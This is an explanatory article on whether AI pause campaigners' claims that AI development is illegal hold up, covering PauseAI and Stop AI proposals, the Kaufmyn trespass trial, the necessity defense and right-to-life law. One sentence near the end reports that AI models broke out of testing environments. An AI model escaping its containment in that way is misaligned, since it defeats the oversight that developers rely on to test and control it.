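# Claims by PauseAI, Stop AI and other pause campaigners that AI development is illegal or criminal

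## What PauseAI and Stop AI say about the law

PauseAI and Stop AI are campaign groups that want governments to halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. Both fear that companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then superintelligence, before anyone knows how to control it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. The groups warn that the consequences could be as bad as human extinction. Some campaigners draw legal conclusions from that warning, saying that AI companies have no right to endanger everyone or that protesters are entitled to break the law to stop them.

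The groups describe the danger differently. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that current models are not an existential threat and that superintelligence might take months or decades to arrive. It puts AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome at about 14%, with a median of 5%. In a press release of July 24, 2025, Stop AI cited a poll of 2,778 researchers for a 19% chance of extinction and added that the danger "might well be imminent". KQED reported that Wynd Kaufmyn, a former computer science teacher who joined Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI, spoke in November 2025 of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. Timing matters legally because Stop AI's members planned to rely in court on the necessity defense, in which a defendant argues that they broke the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

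### The split over law-breaking

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group took its name from a March 2023 open letter by the Future of Life Institute, which is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI has since grown into a network of national chapters. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organization. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* also covers ControlAI, which lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations, and Evitable, which David Krueger of the University of Montreal launched in 2025 to organize the public around AI risk.

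Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they started Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In a November 2025 statement that circulated with WIRED's report of a threat against OpenAI staff, PauseAI US said the two men founded Stop AI because its leadership had refused to let them carry out "illegal direct actions", such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Everyone at a PauseAI protest accepts a code of conduct that makes them responsible for complying with all applicable laws. PauseAI US also vets signs, sometimes rejects those with images of blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear.

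The groups also disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Stop AI considers it too dangerous, while PauseAI would permit it once someone can build it safely. Reichstadter explained this difference in a September 2025 interview, *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, while he was fasting outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic.

Stop AI's leadership has changed, so what Kirchner and Reichstadter said in 2024 and 2025 is good evidence of the group's position then but weaker evidence of its position now. In November 2025 the group expelled Kirchner, whom it accused of assaulting a fellow member and renouncing nonviolence. In April 2026, after an attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that the suspect had never been a member. Stop AI, which five people now lead, added that it had removed both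 of its founders during 2025.

### Four separate statements

People who argue about these groups tend to run together four statements:

- Building AGI is already a crime.
- Building AGI violates human rights.
- The danger justifies breaking the law to stop it.
- New law should forbid it.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A necessity defense doesn't require that anyone else broke the law. Someone who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard may plead necessity, and a protester could in principle do the same for an action against a lawful business if the harm was grave and imminent enough. Human-rights treaties place their duties on states, so a government might fail in its duty to protect people from a company that has committed no offense. A campaigner who asks for a ban usually assumes that none exists yet, though legislatures sometimes restate an old prohibition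 to make it easier to enforce.

Proposals, press releases and doorstep speeches are the right evidence for who made which claims and when, but not for what the law is. That depends on statutes, treaties and court decisions, however sincere the campaigner.

### PauseAI asks for new law

In a proposal dated October 9, 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty. It also called for an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear programs, to approve large training runs and new deployments. Under the proposal, developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, only with a guarantee of safety. One proposed test for "more powerful" is whether training uses over 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. PauseAI urged individual governments, California's in particular,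 to adopt the measure without waiting for the treaty. In a version dated February 4, 2025, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from the headline demand and called for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general systems.

Among the measures to slow AI development in the 2024 proposal, PauseAI calls on governments to hold the creators of AI models liable for criminal acts that people commit with those models. The demand implies that PauseAI believes such liability is missing today, or at least too narrow.

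Asked in its FAQ whether it wants to ban all AI, PauseAI answers that almost all existing systems "would be legal under our proposal" and that most future models "will remain legal, too". The word "remain" implies that such models are legal now. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* uses the treaties against blinding laser weapons and against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as precedents for a pause. In both cases states agreed on a prohibition, rather than prosecuting manufacturers under older law.

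The national chapters also call for new regulation. When more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on February 28, 2026, the organizers wanted chief executives to back a pause publicly, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step towards binding international regulation. In Berlin, about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate on November 1, 2026 to call for an international agreement. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) noted that the British House of Commons had a cross-party bill to ban superintelligence before it, while the Bundestag had nothing comparable. This complaint suggests that the group does not think German law already forbids the work. The demand for a ban has spread well beyond the protest groups, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both the United States and Britain.

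PauseAI came closest to accusing a company of legal wrongdoing in its 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signatories' promises included assessing a model's risks before deploying it and explaining what part, if any, governments play in the testing. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025 and published its first safety report on April 16, with no mention of outside testers. Twelve days later it added a reference to outside testers but did not identify them. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI concluded that Google had "explicitly violated" the promise about governments. But on the same page PauseAI describes the commitments as voluntary and "not enforced in any jurisdiction", so it is accusing Google of bad faith, not of breaking the law.

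In July 2025, Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that campaigners had staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's London offices. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) asked Google to define "deployment", publish a timetable for safety reports and identify its testers, and named a moratorium as the group's ultimate goal.

Rights language is rare in PauseAI's materials, and where it appears it concerns something narrower than survival. PauseAI UK (2025) published an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with comments from members of Parliament. One of these supporters, Baroness Chakrabarti, wrote that the public "has a right to know" how companies test powerful systems. PauseAI's index of its own pages lists well over eighty titles. They concern treaties, regulation, lobbying and broken promises, and none alleges a crime or a human-rights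 violation. Titles alone are thin evidence, but these are consistent with the proposal, the FAQ and the DeepMind pages, where PauseAI never says that developing advanced AI is illegal now. Its harshest language is moral. PauseAI US said in its November 2025 statement that the companies are "putting the entire world at risk", and called this "a moral message, never a threat".

### Stop AI goes further, mostly in speech

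In its written proposal, Stop AI also asks for new law, and for far more of it. The proposal is undated but mentions OpenAI's o3 model, revealed in December 2024. The group wants governments to ban AGI permanently, disband the companies devoted to building it and destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4. It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A new federal agency would enforce protection from AI, and its members would have to believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

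The proposal makes one explicit allegation that AI companies break existing law, and it concerns intellectual property rather than extinction. Stop AI writes that AI-generated content "blatantly ignores all intellectual property and copyright law", because developers train their models on protected work. Even if courts agreed entirely, the violation would lie in how a company obtained its data, so a developer that paid for every book and picture could go on building AGI.

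Stop AI's proposal also asks governments to make sure that AI never infringes on the right to vote, assemble or speak freely. It does not list the right to life, even though the group's main fear is that everyone will die. In a passage on protest tactics, Stop AI calls the US government "tyrannical" for refusing to protect people from AI. A human-rights lawyer might read this as a complaint that the state has failed in its duty to protect life. Stop AI uses it to argue for mass peaceful protest, citing research on how such movements bring down governments, and does not mention a treaty or constitutional provision.

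The group's founders were much more accusatory outside the companies' offices. On February 22, 2025, before chaining OpenAI's front doors shut, Reichstadter said that the work inside was "not a legitimate business", KQED reported. During his hunger strike in September, he told the reporter for Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* that no AI company has "a right" to do what it is doing, "which is consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". Of Stop AI's public statements, this comes closest to saying that AI development violates people's rights. In December, KQED quoted him on the companies' "reckless actions". One Stop AI protester had already gone further in February, interrupting a conference to call the chair of the trust that oversees Anthropic a murderer, according to Transformer.

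Reichstadter cited no statute in these remarks, although "reckless" and "consciously endangering" sound like terms from a criminal code and "murderer" is an accusation of crime. A heckler's insult is weak evidence of what a group believes a court would hold. Stop AI's founders probably thought the companies' conduct was so wrong that it ought to count as criminal. Whether it does depends on the elements of particular offenses, which they did not discuss.

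Stop AI's members were much more definite about their own legal position. At OpenAI's doors, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent direct action against an imminent threat to life. Stop AI had used the same argument in a public notice for a trial that it expected to begin in January 2025, saying its blockades were justified "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". Necessity is the only legal doctrine that Stop AI invoked by name. It would excuse the protesters, but it would not make OpenAI's staff guilty of a crime.

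### Company leaders' warnings as proof of knowledge

Both groups quote the heads of AI companies against themselves. The quotes are relevant to recklessness, which in law means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm without intending the harm. An executive who has publicly warned of extinction cannot easily claim to have been unaware of the danger.

Stop AI based its July 2025 press release on this point. The group quoted Altman as saying that the worst case would be "lights out for all of us", and concluded that OpenAI is "knowingly risking everyone's lives". Kirchner had made the same argument through a bullhorn in February, saying that OpenAI should not exist if it was building "something that they admit could kill us all". Outside Anthropic's offices, Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that the technology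 puts lives at risk.

PauseAI also cites AI companies' own warnings to show that the companies know about the danger, but it does so to persuade the public that the risk is real and does not accuse them of a crime. In May 2023 people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Skeptics suspect that companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful. PauseAI replies in its FAQ that the companies were slow to mention extinction at all, and that they signed because they know the problem is serious.

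The warnings are decent evidence that the speaker was aware of a possible catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that the catastrophe is likely or near. They also don't show that running the risk is unjustified, which recklessness requires as well. OpenAI says that it is developing AGI so that it "benefits all of humanity", and an executive can believe both that a technology might end badly and that careful development is the best way to prevent that. Stop AI responds that the burden of proof lies with the developers, who must demonstrate absolute safety or stop. This is an argument about how society ought to treat such risks, and the press release cites no legal authority for it.

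The quotations also vary in quality. "Lights out" was Altman's description of a worst case, as Stop AI itself noted. The press release also includes a better-known line, in which Altman said that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. The line reads like a joke, and Stop AI's reference for it leads to a survey of AI researchers instead of a recording. A court would want the context and, preferably, testimony from Altman. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's defense team walked onto a San Francisco stage and served Altman with a subpoena so that, in Reichstadter's words, he would testify that he is "consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

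## The San Francisco prosecutions and the necessity defense

Stop AI intended from early on to break the law and defend its actions in court. Before a blockade planned for October 21, 2024, one of its organizers wrote online that members would sit in front of OpenAI's gate and return each time the police released them, until a judge kept them in jail. They would then plead necessity. The group had already blocked the road outside OpenAI's 3rd Street office on September 12 and the entrance to its Florida Street office on September 24. Stop AI announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would go on trial over all three actions on January 6, 2025, and that the date would probably slip by a few weeks, but no member of the group stood trial in San Francisco until 2026.

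### From the chained doors to the trial

According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters on February 22, 2025, and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Police officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chains. KQED noted that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday.

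The subpoena came from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office. Simon and Council (2025) reported in *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* that one of the office's investigators served it on Altman on stage on November 3, 2025, after earlier attempts at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. Stop AI wrote on X that its blockades were meant to slow OpenAI down in "their attempted murder of everyone", and that it looked forward to the first trial in history at which a jury would consider the threat of extinction from AI.

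Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. Kirchner failed to appear that day, and she issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter attended and told reporters outside that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes", according to Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*. The court postponed the trial to December 5. On December 4, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters, where a judge had forbidden him to go. He was in jail without bond the next day, when the court postponed the trial again, to January 29.

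Kaufmyn eventually stood trial without Reichstadter and Kirchner. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that the court had quashed the Altman subpoena in December, though her legal team hoped to reissue it. Reichstadter was free by then and spoke at her press conference. Nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since he disappeared. The outcome of the charges against both men is unknown.

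### Kaufmyn's conviction and sentence

On June 9, 2026, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanors:

- interfering with a business (Penal Code section 602.1(a));
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k));
- unlawful assembly (section 407);
- refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot (section 409).

Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business-interference count. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, attributed this to "first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Begert's full reasons are not known. The First Amendment protects a protester's expression, so the dismissal has no bearing on whether OpenAI's business is lawful. In August, Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*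 still listed business interference among the charges for which Kaufmyn was in jail, perhaps because Jenkins's announcement had included it.

Kaufmyn received a 14-day jail sentence but had to serve only seven days, because each day in custody counts as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. It is not known whether Kaufmyn has appealed her convictions.

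She entered jail on August 14 to serve her sentence. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had spent time in the county jail the previous December, but he was awaiting trial.

In *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026), the Human Rights Research Center condemned the jailing and urged the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately for peaceful protest. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought it farcical that a 69-year-old woman should go to jail while AI executives who warn of extinction do not. Jenkins interpreted the verdict as rejecting the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

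Khan's objection concerns the right to protest and would apply equally to a blockade of a bank. It is weaker because the police offered the group the sidewalk instead of trying to silence it. The sentence was also lighter than Kaufmyn expected. Before the trial, she guessed about 30 days, out of a possible year. Still, a week in jail is a real penalty for sitting in front of a closed office, and people who think peaceful protesters should never go to jail will object even though the sentence might have been longer.

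### Whether the jury considered necessity

No published ruling settles whether the jurors could consider the necessity defense, so their verdict does not show that they rejected it. The matter was still open when the trial began. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the trial would probably last ten days "if we get the necessity defense" and would otherwise be shorter. Two months after the verdict, *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fears justified breaking the law, but it cited no ruling on the defense. Jenkins's remark about means and ends gives a similar impression, but it is a prosecutor's interpretation of a verdict the jurors did not publicly explain.

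Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about advanced AI, testified as an expert witness for Kaufmyn. She said the verdict surprised her because of his testimony. It is unknown what the judge allowed him to say, and the fact that he testified doesn't prove that the jury heard about extinction. In Elon Musk's separate civil case against OpenAI that spring, a federal judge ruled that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported. That order did not apply to Kaufmyn's trial.

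### The six elements on these facts

California judges use a standard instruction to explain the defense to jurors, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). It requires the defendant to prove that:

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
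4. she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would have believed so too;
6. she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant must show that each of the six requirements was more likely met than not. The judge can instruct the jury on necessity only after finding substantial evidence for the defense, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to accept it if they believed the evidence. Many protesters therefore lose the argument before jurors can consider it.

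Kaufmyn's best argument that there was an emergency is that human extinction is the gravest possible harm and nobody knows when the last chance to prevent it will pass. David Krueger of Evitable said at Kaufmyn's press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". California courts have not always required a sudden disaster. In 1998 an appeal court held that a homeless man who slept in a park was entitled to a necessity instruction, since lack of sleep is arguably a significant evil. Stop AI had also planned to testify about harms already under way, and Kaufmyn spoke from jail of surveillance, lost jobs and suicides.

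Prosecutors could answer that Kaufmyn said the risk of extinction was within one to three years, while the necessity defense is meant for harm in the immediate future. The present harms are more immediate, but chaining a closed office probably would not have prevented any of them.

The California Court of Appeal's ruling in *People v. Hsiung* on April 30, 2026 made an emergency even harder to prove. The defendant, Wayne Hsiung, co-founded the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere, whose members entered two Sonoma County poultry farms in 2018 and 2019 to film and remove animals they believed were suffering. The judges held that the trial court was right to refuse a necessity instruction. They adopted a dictionary definition of an emergency as "an unforeseen combination of circumstances", and the activists had taken legal advice, consulted a veterinarian and trained volunteers well beforehand.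 Stop AI also prepared for its protests, announcing its October 2024 blockade in advance and bringing a chain and a padlock in February 2025.

Under the ruling, the more carefully a protester prepares, the weaker the defense becomes. In *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026), Christopher Berry, a lawyer who supported Hsiung's appeal, says that cruelty is still an emergency when it is ongoing. The same could be said of a company that works toward superintelligence every day. But this is an argument for changing California law, and a San Francisco trial judge had to follow the law as the Court of Appeal stated it.

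**No adequate legal alternative.** Stop AI can argue that experts have warned governments for years and that the companies have kept going. Some case law supports treating lawful routes as useless. In a 1974 case about a prisoner who escaped to avoid sexual assault, a court accepted that "a history of futile complaints" could be enough. Prosecutors would first argue that the protesters could have kept speaking from the sidewalk. They could add that PauseAI seeks much the same outcome through marches and lobbying. It also doesn't help Kaufmyn that, after her conviction, she told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning toward City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

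*In re Weller* (1985) is an older case that is closer in substance to Kaufmyn's. Protesters trespassed at a plant that made nuclear missiles, and the court refused them the necessity defense because they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative. The judges in *Hsiung* quoted that decision with approval. Hsiung had complained to the district attorney and the sheriff without result, but the judges still doubted that he had run out of lawful options, because he had not filed a sworn complaint with a magistrate. Kaufmyn had no comparable procedure for getting a magistrate to inspect an AI company. Even so, a judge who thought protest and lobbying were adequate answers to nuclear missiles would probably think the same about AI.

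The necessity defense requires that the defendant's act not create a greater danger than the one it was meant to prevent. This element favors Kaufmyn. The protest was nonviolent, the offices were closed and the police cut the chains. The risk of the chained doors trapping someone in a fire, which a prosecutor could raise, is tiny compared with the danger she feared. A contrasting case is that of seven protesters who went on trial in the same court in May 2026 for stopping traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge two years earlier, in protest at US military support for Israel. Local News Matters reported that hundreds of people were stuck on the bridge for about four hours and that prosecutors emphasized the risk of medical emergencies.

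The bridge defendants could also point to a more immediate harm, an expected assault on the city of Rafah. Two of them testified that their actions were necessary to save lives in Gaza and that they had first tried other routes. One had written to his representative in Congress, spoken at city council meetings and marched in rallies. All seven faced a felony conspiracy charge as well as misdemeanors, and 48 Hills argued that American governments have long used conspiracy laws to deter people from joining controversial causes. Defendants can present evidence of necessity even if the judge never instructs jurors that it is a defense. The two defendants' testimony therefore does not show that the judge let jurors acquit them on that ground, and Russell's appearance at Kaufmyn's trial does not show that the judge there did so either.

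**Actual and reasonable belief.** Few people who heard Kaufmyn would doubt that she fears extinction, and Russell's warnings help make that fear reasonable. But the jury instruction requires a belief that the *act* was necessary to prevent the harm. Her defense is weaker here because locking a door on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, did little to slow OpenAI, and the defendants told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness. Kaufmyn could reply that raising awareness was the means of prevention, since a public that understood the danger would force politicians to act. A juror might find this sincere and still not think it reasonable to believe that locking the door was necessary.

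The necessity defense requires that the defendant did not contribute to the emergency. Kaufmyn is a retired teacher who did not build the systems she fears, so prosecutors have little basis for disputing this element.

Judges also consider public policy, and will not use the necessity defense to overrule a choice the legislature made. A California court refused the defense to a woman who hoarded dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia, because state law expressly allows it. Prosecutors could argue that lawmakers have likewise chosen to regulate AI companies instead of closing them. The comparison is imperfect, since no law expressly authorizes anyone to endanger humanity, but judges would be reluctant to let protesters decide which businesses may open.

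### An honest mistake about necessity

Hsiung lost on necessity but won on a related defense, mistake of law. Trespass under section 602(k) requires a specific intent, such as the intent to interfere with a lawful business. A law professor and a former federal prosecutor had given Hsiung written opinions that his group's plans were legally justified. The Court of Appeal held that jurors should have been allowed to consider whether he honestly believed this, because an honest mistake about the law can show that a defendant lacked the required intent. The court reversed his convictions for conspiracy and for trespass under section 602(k). It upheld his conviction for refusing to leave private property, a general-intent crime to which mistake of law is no defense.

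Section 602(k) is also one of the sections under which the jury convicted Kaufmyn. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" as he chained the doors. If Kaufmyn honestly believed that this right made the blockade legal, she could have raised the same defense to that count. This would also explain why Russell testified, since his evidence could have supported the sincerity of her belief even if the judge had ruled out necessity itself. This is only a guess, but the timing fits, because the ruling came less than six weeks before Jenkins announced the verdict.

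The defense would not have been easy to prove. Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences", which sounds more like she expected to be found guilty than like she thought she had acted legally. The police had also told the group that it was on private property. Attorney John Simpson, advising farm owners in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, warns that even a written opinion from a sympathetic lawyer may fail to establish good faith.

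If Begert refused to let jurors consider such a mistake, Kaufmyn may have grounds to appeal that count. The rule may not last, because both Hsiung and California's attorney general asked the state supreme court to review the decision. The attorney general's office complained that "a belief in necessity is now a defense", and that defendants could use their own moral codes to escape conviction. The outcome of both requests is unknown.

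### What an acquittal would have changed

Stop AI's organizer hoped in 2024 that a successful necessity defense would let the group block AI offices and data centers "to our heart's content". A former appellate law clerk replied online that an acquittal in a trial court generally sets no precedent. Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so a win would not have reached a court that could make binding law. Even with such a precedent, police or OpenAI might still be able to remove the protesters, and OpenAI could sue them for damages.

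The former clerk had deliberately not looked up California law but acknowledged that an acquittal can have informal effects. A prosecutor who loses one case may decide not to bring the next, and another judge may find the first judge's reasoning persuasive. The organizer accepted that the police would keep removing people and admitted that he had not considered a civil suit.

Kaufmyn's conviction doesn't bind later courts, and OpenAI was not a defendant. The jury decided whether she had committed four offenses, not whether OpenAI's work was legal. An acquittal based on necessity would have meant that twelve people agreed a reasonable person could see an emergency in that work. But the guilty verdict doesn't mean the jurors thought the danger was imaginary. They could have believed everything Russell told them and still convicted Kaufmyn because she could have protested from the sidewalk.

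## Whether the right to life obliges states to stop dangerous AI development

Unlike in Kaufmyn's jury trial, where the defendant was a protester, the defendant in a human-rights case would be a government accused of failing to protect people from the AI companies it allows to operate.

### The argument from Article 6

Article 6 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, gives every human being "the inherent right to life" and adds that this right "shall be protected by law". The argument depends on a broad reading of the second phrase, which the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, set out in *General comment No. 36* (2018). Under the comment, states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those created by private people and organizations. They owe due diligence, meaning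 reasonable steps against harm by others, and may be in breach "even if such threats and situations do not result in loss of life". The duty also covers companies based in a state when their activities directly and foreseeably affect the lives of people abroad. General comments are not binding, but international courts give them considerable weight.

Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. A state must protect life from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those that companies create.
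2. Extinction from AI is such a threat, because leading researchers and the developers themselves warn of it.
3. Reasonable measures could reduce the danger.
4. A state that takes none of them is in breach, even if nobody has died.

This would establish a duty to do something. A duty to halt development needs a further premise, that no weaker measure would be adequate.

The fullest scholarly version of this argument is *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, and claim only that the risk is generally thought to be above zero. They derive a firm duty from this uncertain risk using the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this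 is a general principle of international law and that it shapes what Article 6 requires. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, but leave the form of regulation open. Druzin signed the 2023 public statement on extinction risk, so he isn't a neutral observer, though the argument's strength depends on its legal authorities.

The case against the United States need not rely on the precautionary principle. The US ratified the ICCPR in June 1992. In 2023 the White House's updated plan for AI research acknowledged "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", so the government can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. It also knows that companies are trying to build AGI, and licensing and supervision are well within its power. On this reasoning, the US breaches Article 6 if it takes no robust action on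 AGI development. The argument's weak point is foreseeability. One sentence in a research plan shows that officials knew of a possibility, but not that they thought extinction likely or that the law treats every acknowledged possibility as a foreseeable threat.

### Foreseeability when experts disagree

The committee has not defined "reasonably foreseeable" precisely. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection from a known individual, the European Court of Human Rights applied a stricter test, asking whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. It would be hard to show that an AGI nobody has built poses such a risk, especially as PauseAI itself says that current models are not an existential threat.

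Druzin and colleagues reply that the law has changed, citing *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. The committee rejected the islanders' right-to-life claim, partly because Australia still had time to protect them, but found in their favor on rights concerning their homes, family life and culture. A distant threat can therefore fall within Article 6 without the state having breached it yet. Campaigners could answer that the remaining time helps only if the government acts, and that humanity may get just one chance to keep control of a superintelligence.

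The article also relies on European cases about dangerous activities, such as *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). The court held Turkey responsible for failing to protect people living beside a rubbish tip, where a methane explosion killed 39. Officials had received an expert report about the danger roughly two years earlier. The case is good authority for a duty to act on warnings, but the court ruled after the deaths, and engineers already understood how methane explodes. There is no comparable agreement about how AI might kill everyone.

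No human-rights court or treaty body is known to have ruled on extinction risk from AI. The nearest precedent may be a German woman's complaint about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. She feared it would destroy the Earth and wanted Germany to intervene to protect her life. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear the case. It held that she had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the catastrophe, however great the feared damage.

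The AI case is much stronger than the collider case. Physicists overwhelmingly considered the collider safe, whereas prominent AI researchers and the heads of AI companies warn of extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced that their models broke out of testing environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Such evidence probably obliges a government to investigate the danger, but it doesn't settle how much more the government must do.

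### How far the precautionary principle binds states

In climate talks in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said small islands could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." The most influential wording of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which refers only to cost-effective measures.

Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle requires. On the weakest reading, it only permits a state to regulate before the science is settled, which would help a government defend AI restrictions against a trade complaint. On a stronger reading, the state must act. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the duty of due diligence, which it said applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". On the strongest reading, the developer must prove that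 its product is safe. Druzin and colleagues find that logical for AI because developers hold most of the information, but acknowledge that it lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute about pulp mills. Stop AI's demand that developers demonstrate absolute safety therefore depends on the reading with the least legal support.

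It is also uncertain whether the principle applies to AI. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle of law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. In reply, the article cites treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and European rulings on public health. The Human Rights Committee asks states to pay "due regard" to precaution, but does so in a paragraph about the environment. Precaution therefore binds states under particular treaties, and extending it to every dangerous technology would substantially change the law.

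Critics add that precaution ignores the downsides of regulation. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about its existential risks. AI that finds new medicines also protects life, so Article 6 could support either side. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who still favors a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. His position is a good reason for regulation, but he also wants governments to choose the least costly measures that work.

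### What climate law adds

Climate litigation is the closest comparison, because it too involves private companies, future deaths and harm that crosses borders. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to adopt an adequate legal framework, including a carbon budget or similar limits on emissions. An association of more than 2,000 older women had brought the case. The court did not rule separately on the right to life. It left Switzerland wide discretion over how to cut emissions and didn't order any industry to close.

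The ICJ's advisory opinion of July 2025 was broader. The court advised that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that human-rights law also requires them to protect it. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, or for licensing or subsidizing fossil fuels. The same reasoning, applied to AI developers instead of emitters, looks very useful to campaigners.

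The comparison with climate change fails because the evidence about AI is weaker. Governments have approved detailed scientific reports on how emissions cause warming, and people are already dying in heatwaves. Judges can also measure a state's efforts against its own targets and the Paris Agreement. There is no agreed account of how AI would cause extinction, and no equivalent of a carbon budget that a court could use to decide whether a government had done too little. The climate rulings therefore support a duty to regulate serious dangers created by private actors, but they do not establish that AI is one.

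*KlimaSeniorinnen* also shows how hard it is to qualify as a victim. Four women who applied individually failed because they had not shown that climate change affected them personally and severely enough. Individuals who sued over the risk of extinction from AI would have the same difficulty, because extinction would kill everyone and no applicant faces a greater danger than anyone else. The court let the association sue on its members' behalf, but it justified this by the special features of climate change, so an AI campaign group would have to persuade the court to make another exception.

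### Nuclear weapons and the case for a halt

The UN Human Rights Committee sometimes objects to a technology because of what it might do. In General Comment 36, it wrote that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life, and that states must not develop, test or stockpile them and must destroy the ones they have. This is the best evidence in the document that Article 6 can require states to stop developing a technology entirely.

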